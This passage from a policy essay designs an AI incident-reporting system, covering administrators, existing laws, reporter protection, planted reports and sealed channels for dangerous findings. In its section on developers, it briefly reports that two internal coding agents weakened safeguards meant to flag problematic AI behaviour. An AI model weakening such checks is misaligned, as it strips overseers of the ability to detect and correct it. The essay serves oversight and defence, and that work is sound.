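The organiser should publish the result of every investigation, including those that find nothing. Results could fall into five categories: a change in the model, a change in the harness, a fault that was already there, a failure to reproduce the problem, and a problem that replay can't test. After a year, these results would supply the missing record of how often complaints prove right.

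### Who should run it

Dai and colleagues compare the developer, an organisation that uses the product, and an outside body as possible administrators. They count a government agency as an outside body, but its legal powers make it different enough to consider separately.

| Administrator | What it can see | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Logs, numbers of users, release dates | Repair or withdraw a version | Can ignore or hide the findings |
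| Customer organisation, such as a hospital | Its staff's work, and often the right answers | Change its own rules and press the supplier | Sees only its own use |
| Independent body | Reports and publicly available versions | Publish findings and support legal action | No logs and uncertain funding |
| Government agency | Whatever the law makes companies disclose | Require reports and enforce the law | Few specialist staff |

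A developer can investigate fastest, but it is judging its own product and may rely on its own AI to do so. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes. A developer that uses agents to sort complaints would need to store the originals where the agents can't change them.

A hospital or law firm can act on a pattern even if the supplier does nothing. In an example from Dai and colleagues, a hospital finds that its AI scribe repeatedly makes mistakes in appointments about pregnancy complications. The hospital gives its maternity staff temporary rules for using the scribe while it raises the problem with the supplier.

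Independent projects often run out of money. Dai and colleagues mention UberCheats, a browser extension that won praise for helping drivers check their pay but no longer exists. Losing funding is a particular danger for a panel because its results become more valuable with every month of comparable data.

Computer security offers a more durable model. After the Morris worm disrupted much of the early internet in 1988, the US defence research agency and Carnegie Mellon University set up CERT/CC, a centre that still coordinates responses to software flaws. The government funds it and the university supplies the expertise. In medicine, a partnership called RADAR, established in 1998, has found side effects of cancer drugs and anticoagulants that clinical trials and routine reporting had missed. Gailmard and colleagues cite evidence that it found them faster than the FDA alone.

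The work on AI could be divided in the same way. A publicly funded independent body would run the open channel and the panel, and publish the results. Developers would supply release dates, user numbers and old versions for replay. Companies would be legally required to report the most serious events to government.

Gailmard and colleagues propose this division between compulsory and voluntary reports. Developers would have to report a narrow set of severe events, while users and businesses that build on the models could report lesser harms. The US already handles medical device reports this way, requiring manufacturers to report serious problems and letting patients do so voluntarily. Gailmard and colleagues would also send reports of AI failures through existing systems where possible, so that a fault in a medical device goes to the FDA and one in an aircraft goes to the aviation authorities.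 A practitioner panel falls outside their proposal because it measures ordinary performance as well as harm, and it would need separate funding.

### What the law already collects

Current laws cover the compulsory part of this design better than the voluntary part. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It also requires the state's emergency office to create a way for the public to report such incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours.

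A practitioner could therefore use California's channel, but only for an extreme event, such as a loss of control that injures someone. An AI agent that deletes a client's files falls far below the threshold in either state, and a large improvement in a model's bookkeeping isn't an incident.

The EU AI Act comes closer to taking practitioners' reports. Gailmard and colleagues note that it requires companies to notify the authorities of serious incidents, and Dai and colleagues point to two articles that cover reports from individuals. Under Article 85, anyone who has grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules. Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches. A doctor could use these articles to complain about an unlawful diagnostic tool. But they deal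 with breaches of the law, so they would usually not cover a lawful product that has become worse or a model with a surprising new ability.

None of the three laws creates a panel or gives outsiders the user counts they would need to turn reports into rates. Companies can publish such figures without exposing anyone's conversations. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-protecting process to study OpenAI's Codex agent and found that its active users increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. If reports of deleted files had tripled over the same period, reports per user would have fallen by at least 40%. The share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take a skilled person more than eight hours also rose nearly tenfold, so an analyst would need to allow for harder tasks too.

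### Protecting people who report

Aviation shows how to persuade people to report their own mistakes. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates pilots. Pilots and others can voluntarily report near misses and other safety problems. According to Gailmard and colleagues, the system shields people who report from civil liability and from FAA penalties, including suspension of their flying certificates. The public sees only anonymised reports. Gailmard and colleagues credit this approach with significantly improving aviation's safety culture.

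ASRS can offer this because the FAA, which could punish the pilot, has agreed not to. People who report on AI have more to fear from others than from a regulator. An employer may dismiss someone for using a banned chatbot, a client may sue over a leaked document, and an AI company may close the account of someone who tested a forbidden request. A reporting body can't waive these penalties. It could ask developers to promise not to close accounts over good-faith reports, and ask employers to treat a report of banned AI use as a safety matter first. Stronger protection would need legislation. Gailmard and colleagues would deny this protection to anyone guilty of wilful negligence or misconduct.

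Anonymity is easier to provide but makes reports harder to investigate, because an engineer often needs to ask the reporter what happened next. The organiser could give each reporter a random case number and a private page for answering questions, and store any contact details separately from the report. It should also avoid publishing results for very small groups, because a complaint from "a tax lawyer in a town of 5,000 people" may identify its author even without a name.

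### Planted reports

Rivals, investors and angry users all have reasons to send false reports. Dai and colleagues compare the danger to review bombing, in which a crowd floods a product's page with hostile ratings. A few false reports can distort a small count. In the earlier example, where the system expects eight reports a week and raises an alarm at 14, six invented reports on top of the expected eight would set it off.

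False reports can also hide a fault. In the earlier example of the proportional reporting ratio, 800 extra reports about model B deleting files lowered model A's ratio from 3.5 to 0.3. Model A's developer could plant such reports, concealing its own problem and damaging a rival.

A panel is much harder to manipulate. With 20 members and a true success rate of 50%, each corrupt member who reports only successes adds 2.5 percentage points to the panel's reported rate. A rival would have to recruit nine members to produce a false rise of 22 points. Developers might instead try to identify the panel's accounts and give them better service, so members should test through ordinary paid accounts and keep their membership private.

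The best defence against false reports in the open channel is to treat each report as a lead until replay or other evidence confirms it. Replay helps guard against invented transcripts because a model can't repeat a fault it doesn't have. Developers could also digitally sign exported transcripts, which would reveal any later editing. Large numbers of false reports would still waste investigators' time, as curl's maintainers discovered. Dai and colleagues mention paying for reports that turn out to be true, but curl's rewards attracted junk as well as real discoveries. Paying panel members for their time, whatever they find, gives them no reason to exaggerate.

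Sincere campaigns need different treatment from fraudulent ones. The users who protested against the loss of GPT-4o were sincere, but they had read and encouraged one another. An analyst should keep their reports, group them as one campaign, and check their claims about the model by replay.

### Confidential and dangerous material

The tasks that practitioners understand best often contain information they can't share. An accountant can't send a client's ledger to a public body, and deleting the client's name may not be enough if the payments identify the business. One solution is for the accountant to invent a ledger with the same layout and awkward features, then run the task again. If the fault reappears, the accountant can send the invented ledger to the investigators. If it doesn't, the differences between the two ledgers may indicate the cause.

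A substitute won't always work, especially if the fault depends on some unnoticed detail of the original. When it doesn't, the employer can run the replay itself. The reporting body would send a script that runs the task 100 times on each version, and the employer would return only the number of successes. Nobody outside could check the files, so the result would be weaker evidence than an open replay, but stronger than an unsupported complaint.

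Some reports could help others cause harm if published. A security engineer might discover that a model writes working attacks on hospital equipment, or a biologist might receive usable advice on making a pathogen more infectious. The form should include a question about such content before it accepts a transcript, and direct reporters who answer yes to a sealed channel that only a few vetted specialists can read. Panel members and outside researchers should never receive the details. Engineers should not replay the task on an ordinary server, because each run could produce another copy of the dangerous answer.

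Software security has a suitable procedure called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the supplier privately, and they agree to publish only after a repair is ready. An AI company may be able to block a dangerous answer quickly, but it can't recall a model whose files people have downloaded. For such models, the reporting body may have to withhold the method indefinitely and warn those who could defend against it, such as makers of hospital equipment.

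Secrecy also makes it easier for a company to do nothing. For each sealed case, the reporting body should publish the date it arrived, the general type of hazard, the developer's name and whether the developer has fixed the problem. If the developer misses a deadline for fixing it, the reporting body should refer the case to a government agency that can compel a response.
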